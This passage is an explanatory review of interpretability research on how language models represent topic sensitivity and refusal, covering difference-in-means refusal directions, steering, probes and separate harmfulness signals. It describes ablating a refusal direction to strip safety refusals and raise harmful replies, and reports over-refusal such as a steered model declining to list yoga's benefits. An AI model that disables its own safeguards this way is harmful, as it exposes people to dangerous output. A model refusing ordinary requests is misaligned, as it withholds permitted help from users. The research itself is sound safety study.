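# Do language models represent topic sensitivity by degree or by category?

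## How to tell a graded representation from a categorical one

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, treat some subjects more cautiously than others. They will answer a request for a bread recipe, but may refuse, hedge or change the subject when asked about nerve agents or suicide, and some may do the same when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Topic sensitivity is a convenient name for this difference in treatment. Since 2024, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found internal signals that accompany this caution, and have made models refuse more or less often by changing those signals.

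People still disagree about whether there is one general "sensitive topic" signal or several narrower ones, and whether the signal rises by degrees or flips at a boundary. If it rises by degrees, someone monitoring a model could use it to see a conversation drifting towards a refusal before it gets there, and someone adjusting the model could use it to turn the model's caution down a little. Neither would be possible through a signal that flips at a boundary.

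### Directions and readings

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and sends it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write what one layer does as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

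where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, the attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Layers only ever add, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation.

Much of the work on sensitivity assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the reading of an activation h along it is the number s = h · v, which we get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. In a toy example with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may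 not be the only way a model represents refusal.

The usual way to find a direction is difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

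Dividing r by its length gives the direction v, and the length measures how far apart the two averages are. Each layer and token position has its own vector, so researchers have to choose one. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that worked best when they intervened with it.

The two interventions that matter are steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, h' = h + αv, where α is the dose. Because v has length 1, a dose of α raises the reading by exactly α. In the toy model, a dose of 1 turns (2, 1) into (2.6, 1.8), with a reading of 3.0. Ablation removes the component along the direction, h' = h − (h · v)v, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the reading to zero. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of political censorship in open models, multiplies the subtracted part by factors from 2 to 20. A factor of 2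 reverses the sign of the reading without changing its size, so "ablation" in that study pushes the model past neutral.

Readings depend on the length of the activation vectors, which changes from layer to layer. Cosine similarity removes this dependence by dividing the dot product a · b by the product of the lengths of a and b, which gives a value from −1 to 1. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses it to follow prompts through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the cosine is near zero in roughly the first eight layers, climbs steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or above. For benign prompts, it stays around zero on average. Researchers also take the cosine between two directions to test whether a model represents, for example, "harmful" and "politically sensitive" as the same thing. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions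 typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a value of 0.3 is well beyond chance but still very far from the value of 1 for identical directions.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. A linear probe computes w · h + b and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Its weight vector w, scaled to length 1, is also a direction, so a probe yields readings too. High accuracy means the information is present in the activation, but finding out whether the model uses it takes steering or ablation.

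Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions from many unlabeled activations. They approximate each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of those directions, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and people name it after the text that activates it.

A latent can look categorical even when the model's own representation is graded. In JumpReLU, a common design, a latent stays at exactly zero until its input passes a learned threshold and then jumps to the full value, so an abrupt onset may come from the tool rather than the model. "A is for Absorption" describes another possible cause, called feature absorption. A latent for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Similarly, a general "sensitive topic" latent could be inactive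 on exactly the topics that have their own latents, and look patchy or categorical for that reason alone.

### Four things that "sensitive" can mean

A difference-in-means direction captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts, so its meaning depends on how the sets are chosen. People use the word "sensitive" for at least four different distinctions between prompts.

A prompt may be sensitive because its topic is grim or delicate, as when a historian asks how army doctors treated gas casualties in 1917. That question involves chemical weapons but asks for nothing dangerous. A prompt may also ask for harmful help with an everyday topic, such as wording a message to frighten a former partner into silence. Other prompts are politically taboo. A factual answer about Tiananmen Square harms nobody, but the Chinese government does not want it given, and some models built under its rules avoid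 it. Frank therefore extracts a political direction and a safety direction from separate sets of prompts.

Refusal is a behavior of the model rather than a property of the prompt. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests and sometimes comply with harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 safe prompts of ten types to test for over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it mentions a sensitive topic or shares wording with a harmful one. A newer benchmark, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), marks the key words in each prompt that may trigger the refusal.

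At least one of these distinctions shows up inside models. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing whether the model interprets the instructions as harmful.

Harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues define the refusal direction by contrasting prompts that a model refuses with prompts it answers, while Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. The models Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly every harmful request and almost no harmless one, so on that data the two contrasts divide the prompts in practically the same way. Subtracting one group from the other therefore can't show whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness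 or refusal. Distinguishing them requires prompts that are harmful but answered, or harmless but refused.

### Graded, categorical, and graded with a threshold

A representation is graded if its reading takes intermediate values that track intermediate degrees of what it represents. It is categorical if its readings fall into a few separate levels, with a jump at each boundary and little meaningful variation within a level. Readings within a level still differ from prompt to prompt, but the differences come from wording, length and other incidental features.

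Behaviour alone cannot settle which one a model has, because a graded reading can feed into a threshold. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a model refuses with probability

p = σ(4(s − 2.5)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and s is the reading along some sensitivity direction. The threshold sits at 2.5, where the model refuses half the time, and the 4 sets how steep the change is. Now take three prompts on one subject, one mild, one middling and one severe, in two imaginary models that share this rule.

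| Invented prompt | Graded model: reading | Chance of refusal | Categorical model: reading | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Middling | 2.0 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.98 |
| Severe | 3.5 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 0.98 |

The graded model's reading for the middling prompt is exactly halfway between its readings for the other two. Its refusal rates don't show this, because most of the change in behaviour happens between readings of 2 and 3. Judged by refusals alone, both models seem to have a switch, but in different places. With a gentler rule, σ(s − 2.5), the graded model's same three readings would give refusal rates of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.73, which would not look like a switch.

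In the graded model, a small push along the direction, a dose of 1, raises the middling prompt's reading from 2.0 to 3.0 and its refusal rate from 0.12 to 0.88. The same push raises the mild prompt's refusal rate from almost zero to about 0.02. A monitor that tracked the reading could detect that the middling prompt was near the refusal threshold. In the categorical model, none of the three prompts is near the threshold, and the reading would give the monitor no information beyond the refusals themselves.

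Human speech perception is a real example of this arrangement. The sounds b and p differ mainly in the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice, and listeners who must choose between "beach" and "peach" switch quite sharply from one to the other as the delay increases. *Moving away from deficiency models*, a paper on bilingual listeners, describes an earlier experiment that tracked people's eyes while they chose. They looked more at the picture of the peach when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero, even on trials where they then clicked on the beach. The process leading up to the all-or-nothing click was therefore graded.

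### Three ways to be fooled

A probe trained on yes/no labels still gives a continuous score, because the formula w · h + b returns a decimal for every prompt. A score of 0.7 may mean only that the prompt is atypical or long, rather than fairly sensitive. The final squashing step can also make a graded signal look like two separate groups, because it crowds high scores together near 1 and low ones near 0. The raw value before squashing is better to examine because it doesn't have this distortion.

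*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of probes on AI systems that grade reasoning, treats its probe outputs as ranking scores rather than probabilities, because any rescaling that preserves their order would leave its results unchanged. A better approach is to collect graded labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) fits an ordinal probe to expert ratings from 1 to 5 and tests it on 320 summaries. An ordinal probe uses the order of the ratings, such as the fact that 4 lies between 3 and 5. Studies of topic sensitivity could fit the same kind of probe to prompts rated for sensitivity.

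A group's mean reading does not show how the individual readings are distributed. If the prompts at the middle level of a test have a mean reading of 2.0, they may all lie near 2.0, or half may lie at 0.5 and half at 3.5. The first pattern would be good evidence for a graded signal, while the second is what a categorical signal looks like when the prompts straddle its boundary. Under the invented rule, the refusal rate is 12 percent if all the prompts are at 2.0 and 49 percent for the mixture. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* points out a similar problem with listeners, who may answer very consistently from trial to trial even when their average curve rises gently, so the slope of the average does not reveal how noisy the single responses are. A smooth line through group means is therefore weak evidence for either kind of representation unless the plot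 also shows the individual readings.

The third problem is that a linear probe can sort a few dozen prompts perfectly by any labels, even random ones, if the space has several thousand dimensions. Frank confirmed this with 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points in general position in every possible way. On a sheet of paper, for example, a straight line can separate three points by colour, whichever of two colours each one has, as long as the points do not all lie on one line. A few dozen prompts are far below the limit for a space of several thousand dimensions.

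A probe with enough capacity can place each training prompt almost exactly on its label. A histogram of its readings on those prompts will then have two tight clusters whatever the activations look like, so it can't show whether the representation is graded or categorical. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on random labels, and counting only the accuracy that the real labels add. A simpler precaution is to judge a probe only on prompts it wasn't trained on.

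### Tests that can tell them apart

The most direct test uses a set of prompts that differ in small steps along one property while everything else stays fixed. A graded signal should rise with each step, while a categorical one should stay flat, jump, and stay flat again. Such prompts are hard to write because a worse request usually also contains different words.

A high rank correlation can come from either a graded or a categorical response, so telling them apart requires looking at how many distinct levels there are and where the steps fall. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a study of model behaviour, had a model turn ten intensity words into numbers. The rank correlation between the expected order and the outputs was 0.845, but the ten words produced only five different median outputs. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all came out at 0.50 with no variation over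 30 runs each, and "moderately" came out lower, at 0.45. A pure on/off switch that flips halfway up a ten-step scale has a rank correlation of 0.87 with that scale.

With several paraphrases at each level of sensitivity, a second test is to look at how the readings are distributed within a level. At the middle levels, a graded signal produces one cluster of readings around an intermediate value, while a categorical signal produces two clusters, one on each side of that value, with a gap between them. Away from the boundary, the readings can be compared with human ratings. If people rate some refused prompts as worse than others and the readings follow those ratings, the signal varies by degree even though the model refuses all of those prompts.

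Dose-response curves test what the model does with a reading after it has formed. The experimenter steers at many doses and plots the behaviour against the dose. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, half of which a person of that kind would endorse and half reject. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer, log(p / (1 − p)), at dose m as a · m + b, plus a term that grows with the number of examples in the prompt. On held-out doses, the predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98. The invented rule above has the same form, since its log-odds are 4(s − 2.5) and a dose of m adds 4m to them. A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve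 in probability, so a slight extra dose near the middle flips the behaviour while the underlying variable moves evenly.

The fit holds only over a moderate range of doses, and it describes averages over many questions. The same steering method had no clear effect on at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

Steering curves can differ in shape even within one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an agent and found three kinds of curve. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew smoothly with the dose until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at middle doses, then settled into a different stable pattern after a range of doses that broke the formatting. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user, without replacing it with another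 behavior. How accurately a probe could read a trait did not predict its kind of curve. A sudden jump under steering may therefore mark either a boundary in the representation or the dose at which the model starts to break.

A more basic limit of steering is that it can set a reading to 2.0 even if no real prompt produces that value. The dose-response curve then describes how the later layers respond to a value that the earlier layers never produce, so a smooth curve is compatible with a categorical representation. Testing whether the model produces intermediate values itself requires real prompts that increase in sensitivity step by step.

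The held-out-topic test checks whether a model has one sensitivity signal or a separate one for each topic. The experimenter trains a probe on every topic but one, say on drugs, weapons and self-harm, and tests it on the missing one, fraud. A probe can fit random labels by memorising its training prompts, but it then scores at chance on the held-out topic. If the probe succeeds, the topics share some signal. That signal could still be trivial, such as a suspicious tone that all the sensitive prompts have and the controls lack, so good studies match each sensitive prompt with a control of the same form. The test gives little evidence about whether the signal is graded or categorical, because both shared and topic-specific signals can take either form.

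### Distances across a boundary

The last test measures distances between activations, so it does not need a direction. It adapts the classic criterion for categorical perception in people. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes this criterion as listeners easily telling apart two sounds from different categories but doing poorly with two equally distant sounds from the same category. If a model's signal is categorical, activations should be further apart for two prompts on opposite sides of the boundary than for two prompts that differ by the same amount but are on the same side.

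Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this test to numbers rather than sensitive topics. The study is useful here because its method is explicit and its controls are good. Six models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters read sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", with the numbers from 4 to 20 in place of the 9. Cacioli averaged the activations for each number over four sentences, measured the distance between every pair of numbers, and compared how well two formulas predicted those distances. The continuous formula is |log x − log y|, because models, like people, space numbers more tightly as they get larger. The categorical formula adds a constant when one number has one digit and the other has two. Under the continuous formula, 9 and 10 should be slightly closer together (0.105) than 8 and 9 (0.118). If digit count acts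 as a category, 9 and 10 should be much further apart than 8 and 9.

The formula with the added constant fitted better in all six models, at every layer of the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere. The advantage of the added constant was several times larger at the boundary between 99 and 100 than at the boundary between 9 and 10.

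The control boundary makes this persuasive. Cacioli ran the same analysis with a pretend boundary at 15, where nothing about the numerals changes, and there the continuous formula fit better in all six models. Without that check, the result at 10 might have reflected general unevenness in how models space numbers, or a formula that fits better wherever the break is placed. The matching control at 150 was less clean, since the formula with a break still fit slightly better there, by 0.01 to 0.04 in rank correlation, compared with 0.16 to 0.48 at 100.

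The results also partly supported a graded representation. The continuous formula fitted well in most models, with a best rank correlation of 0.92 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the added constant raised it only to 0.94. Whether a pair crossed the boundary explained a further 5 to 27 percent of the variation in distance, depending on the model. So these models place numbers along a graded scale with a gap at the boundary. Topic sensitivity could be represented the same way, and an experiment that tests only for a purely graded or purely categorical representation would miss it.

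Cacioli also repeated the test with temperatures from −20 to 100 degrees. English has the categories hot and cold, but the written form does not change at the border between them. None of the six models showed a gap. Cacioli takes this to mean that the visible form of the input, here the number of digits, is enough to produce a gap, and that knowing a category was not enough in this case. The second conclusion rests on a single, rather vague pair of categories, as the paper acknowledges.

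Gaps between categories are hard to test for with sensitive topics. The line between an acceptable question and an unacceptable one is often as vague as the line between warm and hot, so a gap may never form. In other cases a single loaded word marks the line, and a jump in the reading there might be a response to the word rather than to the sensitivity. A series of increasingly sensitive questions therefore needs a control step where the wording changes just as much but the sensitivity stays the same.

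In another experiment in the study, run only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli found the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and pushed activations along it while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where the gap between the categories was far easier to see. A clear jump between categories at a layer therefore does not show that the model's behaviour depends on that layer, and a measurement there could accurately describe something the model hardly uses.

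## The single refusal direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that previewed the study, they hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce one intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

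### Choosing one direction

For each model, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" averages activations separately over 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The activations come from the template tokens between the user's text and the reply, where the model has processed the whole request but generated nothing yet.

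Generating full replies to compare the candidate directions from every layer and token position would have been slow, so the comparison used only the first token of each reply. A chat model opens its refusals with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot", so the probability P that the reply starts with the first token of such a phrase is a fair estimate of the probability of refusal. The refusal metric is the log-odds of P, which is zero when P is one half.

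They tried each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one whose ablation lowered the metric most on the harmful instructions. They ruled out candidates that didn't raise the metric above zero when added to harmless instructions, and candidates whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They also excluded the last layers, where a direction might represent only the word "I".

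### Ablation and addition

The table gives the average metric for the winning direction in seven of the models, with the probability of refusal that corresponds to it.

| Model | Harmful, direction ablated: log-odds | Probability | Harmless, direction added: log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | under 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Llama-2 7B | −5.3 | 0.005 | 5.9 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | under 0.001 | 7.7 | over 0.999 |
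| Llama-3 70B | −7.8 | under 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 0.014 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | under 0.001 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Ablation nearly eliminated refusals in all seven, while the effect of addition varied widely. These instructions were also used to select the direction, so the scores probably overstate the method's effectiveness slightly.

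The main tests used new prompts. The ablation test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud and disinformation. A reply got a refusal score of 1 if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score of 1 if a guard model classified it as safe. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the average refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Refusal rates fell in the other models too.

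On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, ablation raised the share of harmful replies from 7.0 to 79.2 percent in Qwen 7B and from 8.5 to 78.0 percent in Qwen 72B. In Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to only 22.6 percent with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content that is placed before the conversation. Without that prompt, the share after ablation was 79.9 percent. Written instructions can apparently prevent some harmful replies from Llama-2 even without the direction, but the same system prompt had little effect on Qwen.

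Arditi and colleagues also added the direction to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, and the models began refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This explanation suggests that the direction may represent danger as much as refusal, a question Arditi and colleagues leave open. They also found that harmful prompts already produce high activations along the direction in base models, which have had no safety training and do not refuse, so safety training seems to have linked refusal to an existing signal.

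### What the study leaves open about degree

These results show that the direction strongly influences refusal, but they cannot show whether the signal rises by degrees. The experiments used blatantly harmful instructions and mundane harmless ones, with nothing in between. Arditi and colleagues further sharpened the contrast by removing harmful instructions that a model would probably answer, and harmless ones it would probably refuse, from the validation and test sets. A graded signal and a switch would both be high for one group of instructions and low for the other, so either could yield a direction that influences refusal.

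The scoring also hid partial refusals. Asked for a bomb tutorial, an ablated Gemma 7B produced roughly a recipe for bath bombs, which counted as neither a refusal nor a harmful response. An ablated Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help but then outlined the plan, which counted as a refusal.

The study also did not vary the strength of the addition. It always added the full difference between the two averages, which moves an average harmless prompt to the position of an average harmful one. The preview post also used a single strength. Llama-3 70B would have been worth examining further, because its average after the addition was close to even odds of refusal. This could mean that the outcome was uncertain on every request, or that the model firmly refused some requests and answered the rest.

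There is weak evidence that the direction affects answers even when a model doesn't refuse. Ablation barely changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered all 13 models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the normal Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version offered possible reasons for the secrecy. Removing the direction made the answer less careful, although the normal model hadn't refused. This could mean that a moderate value along the direction makes a model somewhat cautious, but ablation may also have damaged something unrelated.

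Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, did vary the strength. They also explain why adding the same amount can affect two prompts differently. Suppose harmless prompts have an average reading of 0.5 and harmful prompts 3.5. Adding 3 raises the averages to 3.5 and 6.5, so the two groups still differ. Marshall and colleagues therefore replaced each prompt's reading with a chosen value, on a scale where 0 is the harmless average and 1 the harmful average, and plotted the probability of refusal in Llama-3 8B against that value.

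If the reading alone determined refusal, harmful and harmless prompts would follow the same curve. The curves were closer than under plain addition, but they nearly coincided only at values just beyond the ends of the scale. Between the ends, some other property of the prompt apparently still influences refusal. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be slightly inaccurate, or that replacing the reading does not erase all the information about refusal. Because the prompts came from the two extremes, the curves can't show whether a borderline request would produce an intermediate reading.

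### Clusters in a two-dimensional picture

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (January 2025), Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues challenged the idea that refusal lies along one line. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six small models, none above 3.2 billion parameters, and reduced the activations to a few dimensions in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, projects the activations onto the directions in which they vary most. The nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points in the full space close together after the reduction.

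Hildebrandt and colleagues measured how well the two groups separated with the generalized discrimination value. After rescaling the data, this score takes the average distance between points in the same group, subtracts the average distance between points in different groups, and adjusts for the number of dimensions. Zero means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP, and the nonlinear methods separated the groups better than PCA in all six models. At one middle layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the harmful instructions also split into several sub-clusters, which they read as a possible sign of finer features within harmfulness.

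The evidence for a nonlinear refusal mechanism is weak. The scores were computed on the activations after dimensionality reduction, so the gap between −0.44 and −0.89 partly reflects how each method reduces them. UMAP and t-SNE can distort the distances between groups and split a continuous cloud of points into separate clusters. Finding the same clusters in the full activation space would be much stronger evidence.

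The labels are another weakness. They mark instructions as harmful or harmless, and the study reports no refusal rates or interventions. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the groups best at the first layer, where the difference probably comes from wording. The sub-clusters could also reflect subject matter or stock phrasing, with hacking requests in one cluster and fraud requests in another.

Even real sub-clusters would be compatible with a single refusal direction, because prompts can differ by topic along many other directions while their readings along this one rise smoothly or jump. The preview by Arditi and colleagues reported that the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts in the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B. That doesn't rule out further structure, and later intervention studies found several refusal directions. Learning about degree from the clusters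 would require comparing the readings within each cluster with the severity of its prompts.

### Refusal during written reasoning

The 13 chat models reply immediately, but reasoning models first write a chain of thought, and the decision to refuse may form while they write it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, trained a classifier to predict whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would refuse. The classifier predicted better from activations during the reasoning than from activations at the end of the prompt, where chat models already have a clear refusal signal.

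*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, an expanded version of the study, covers four models. For each prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled up to five chains of thought and five replies to each chain. A judge model scored the replies from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance, with deflection at about 0.25 and hedged partial help at about 0.5. In the DeepSeek model, the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt averaged 0.212, and fell to 0.108 when they also held the chain of thought fixed. The prompt therefore doesn't fully determine how far the model complies, and much of the remaining variation comes from differences in the chain of thought.

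Some prompts produced only scores at the extremes of the scale, although it allows for partial refusals. For one request about identity theft, which Yamaguchi and colleagues singled out for its high variance, five chains of thought led to scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, each identical across ten replies. The overall average was therefore 0.4, although none of the replies was a partial refusal. On some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning decided the outcome. Two opening sentences that restated the same request in slightly different words led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.60. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed more gradually over the reasoning. The two models differ in both size and training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

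In the DeepSeek Llama model, ablating a direction taken from the reasoning affected refusal far more than ablating one taken from the end of the prompt, but in the other three models the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. Ablation also typically reduced performance on hard reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent, so refusal is harder to isolate in these models than in the chat models.

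The decision to refuse seems to depend partly on the model's written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) steered the same DeepSeek model away from refusal on 100 requests that it normally refuses. Steering reversed 39 percent of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. A dose-response curve for a reasoning model would therefore depend on whether the experimenter lets the reasoning change.

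In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score token by token. In poorly aligned models, the score on harmful prompts rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the reply. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. This is the clearest evidence here of both gradual and sudden change, but the score changes over time rather than with the severity of the request. It can climb slowly during the reasoning and still reach the same level for a mild request as for a severe one. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chat, so a harmful topic alone might raise the score. They also plotted probabilities, which compress differences near 0 and 1.

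A study of medical models, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), also suggests that the decision to refuse comes late. Signs of concern appeared while the model was reading an unsafe request. Refusal language appeared at that stage in only 5 of 14 refused cases, but in all 14 while the model was generating its output. In six other cases, the same signs of concern appeared but the model complied.

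The shortcuts that worked for detecting refusals in chat models are unreliable for reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so a metric based on the first token would miss many refusals. In a check on 50 harmful instructions, Yang and colleagues found that phrase matching caught only 36 percent of the refusals that human annotators had marked.

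## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate signals

The prompts that Arditi and colleagues used could not show whether the direction they found represents harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and four colleagues separated the two by adding harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Two tokens at the end of a prompt

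When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that follow the user's text, the models refused significantly fewer harmful instructions. This suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens, so the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the entire request by either point.

At each token, the researchers grouped the harmful instructions that the model refused into one cluster and the harmless instructions that it answered into another. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the prompts the model mishandled, which were the harmful ones it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

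| Prompt | At the last token of the instruction | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the answered cluster |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

The models seem to group prompts by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by upcoming refusal or compliance at the end of the template. The last token of the instruction was the only one of the neighbouring tokens Zhao and colleagues checked where every model grouped both accepted harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts by harmfulness.

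They acknowledge another possible explanation for the right-hand column. A model might represent the harmfulness of these prompts incorrectly by the last template token, in which case the clusters there would still reflect harmfulness. They used steering to rule this out.

### Steering the judgement of harm

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues instead had the models answer a question about the request. They told the models that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. They call this the reply inversion task because the model has to use a word of agreement to report harm and a word of refusal to report none.

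Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The conference slides also show the opposite case, a request to make a bomb. There, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, since it pushed the models towards a word they would never use to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the models' judgement of harm. "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a refusal word, so the direction may just make "No" more likely, regardless of how the model judges harm. The bomb example fits that explanation. In the discussion under their forum summary, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction mostly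 elicits refusal words directly. They expected that, without the forced choice, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give a reply like "No".

The effect of the harmfulness direction doesn't appear in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the task, and steering flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first run flipped 23 percent, but a stricter run, which used a random direction of the same size as a control, flipped none.

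Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, but this is hard to interpret because the directions come from different tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from a later token. When both directions were taken from the instruction's last token, using overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.977 after rescaling. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harm and refusal directions are highly aligned wherever both can be estimated, at 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum. The mishandled prompts and the steering results are therefore much stronger evidence for two signals than the cosine is.

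### A graded judgement behind a yes-or-no decision

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, one can be graded and the other categorical. A model could represent a request as somewhat harmful at the end of the instruction, and a few tokens later convert that into a refusal signal that is either low or high. An experimenter who measured only at the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal direction, would then find the categorical signal and miss the graded one just before it.

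Zhao and colleagues did not test whether models represent harmfulness by degree, since their prompts came in only two levels of harm. Later work by Weng, He and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, hints at intermediate values. It scored how strongly models recognise harm in a prompt, and harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused scored higher on average than harmless prompts that it answered. Zhao and colleagues had found that these wrongly refused prompts were closer to the harmless cluster. Both results can hold if the prompts lie between the harmless and harmful clusters. But the average could also be higher because the model treats some of them as fully harmful and the rest as harmless.

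Zhao and colleagues also used this separation to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to, without training a second model. On harmful requests to which attackers had added persuasive arguments, it was 75 percent accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. It still worked after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions, because the harmfulness signal hardly changed. These accuracies are for a two-way classification, so they don't measure whether Latent Guard's readings also follow small changes in wording.

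### Different harms, similar refusals

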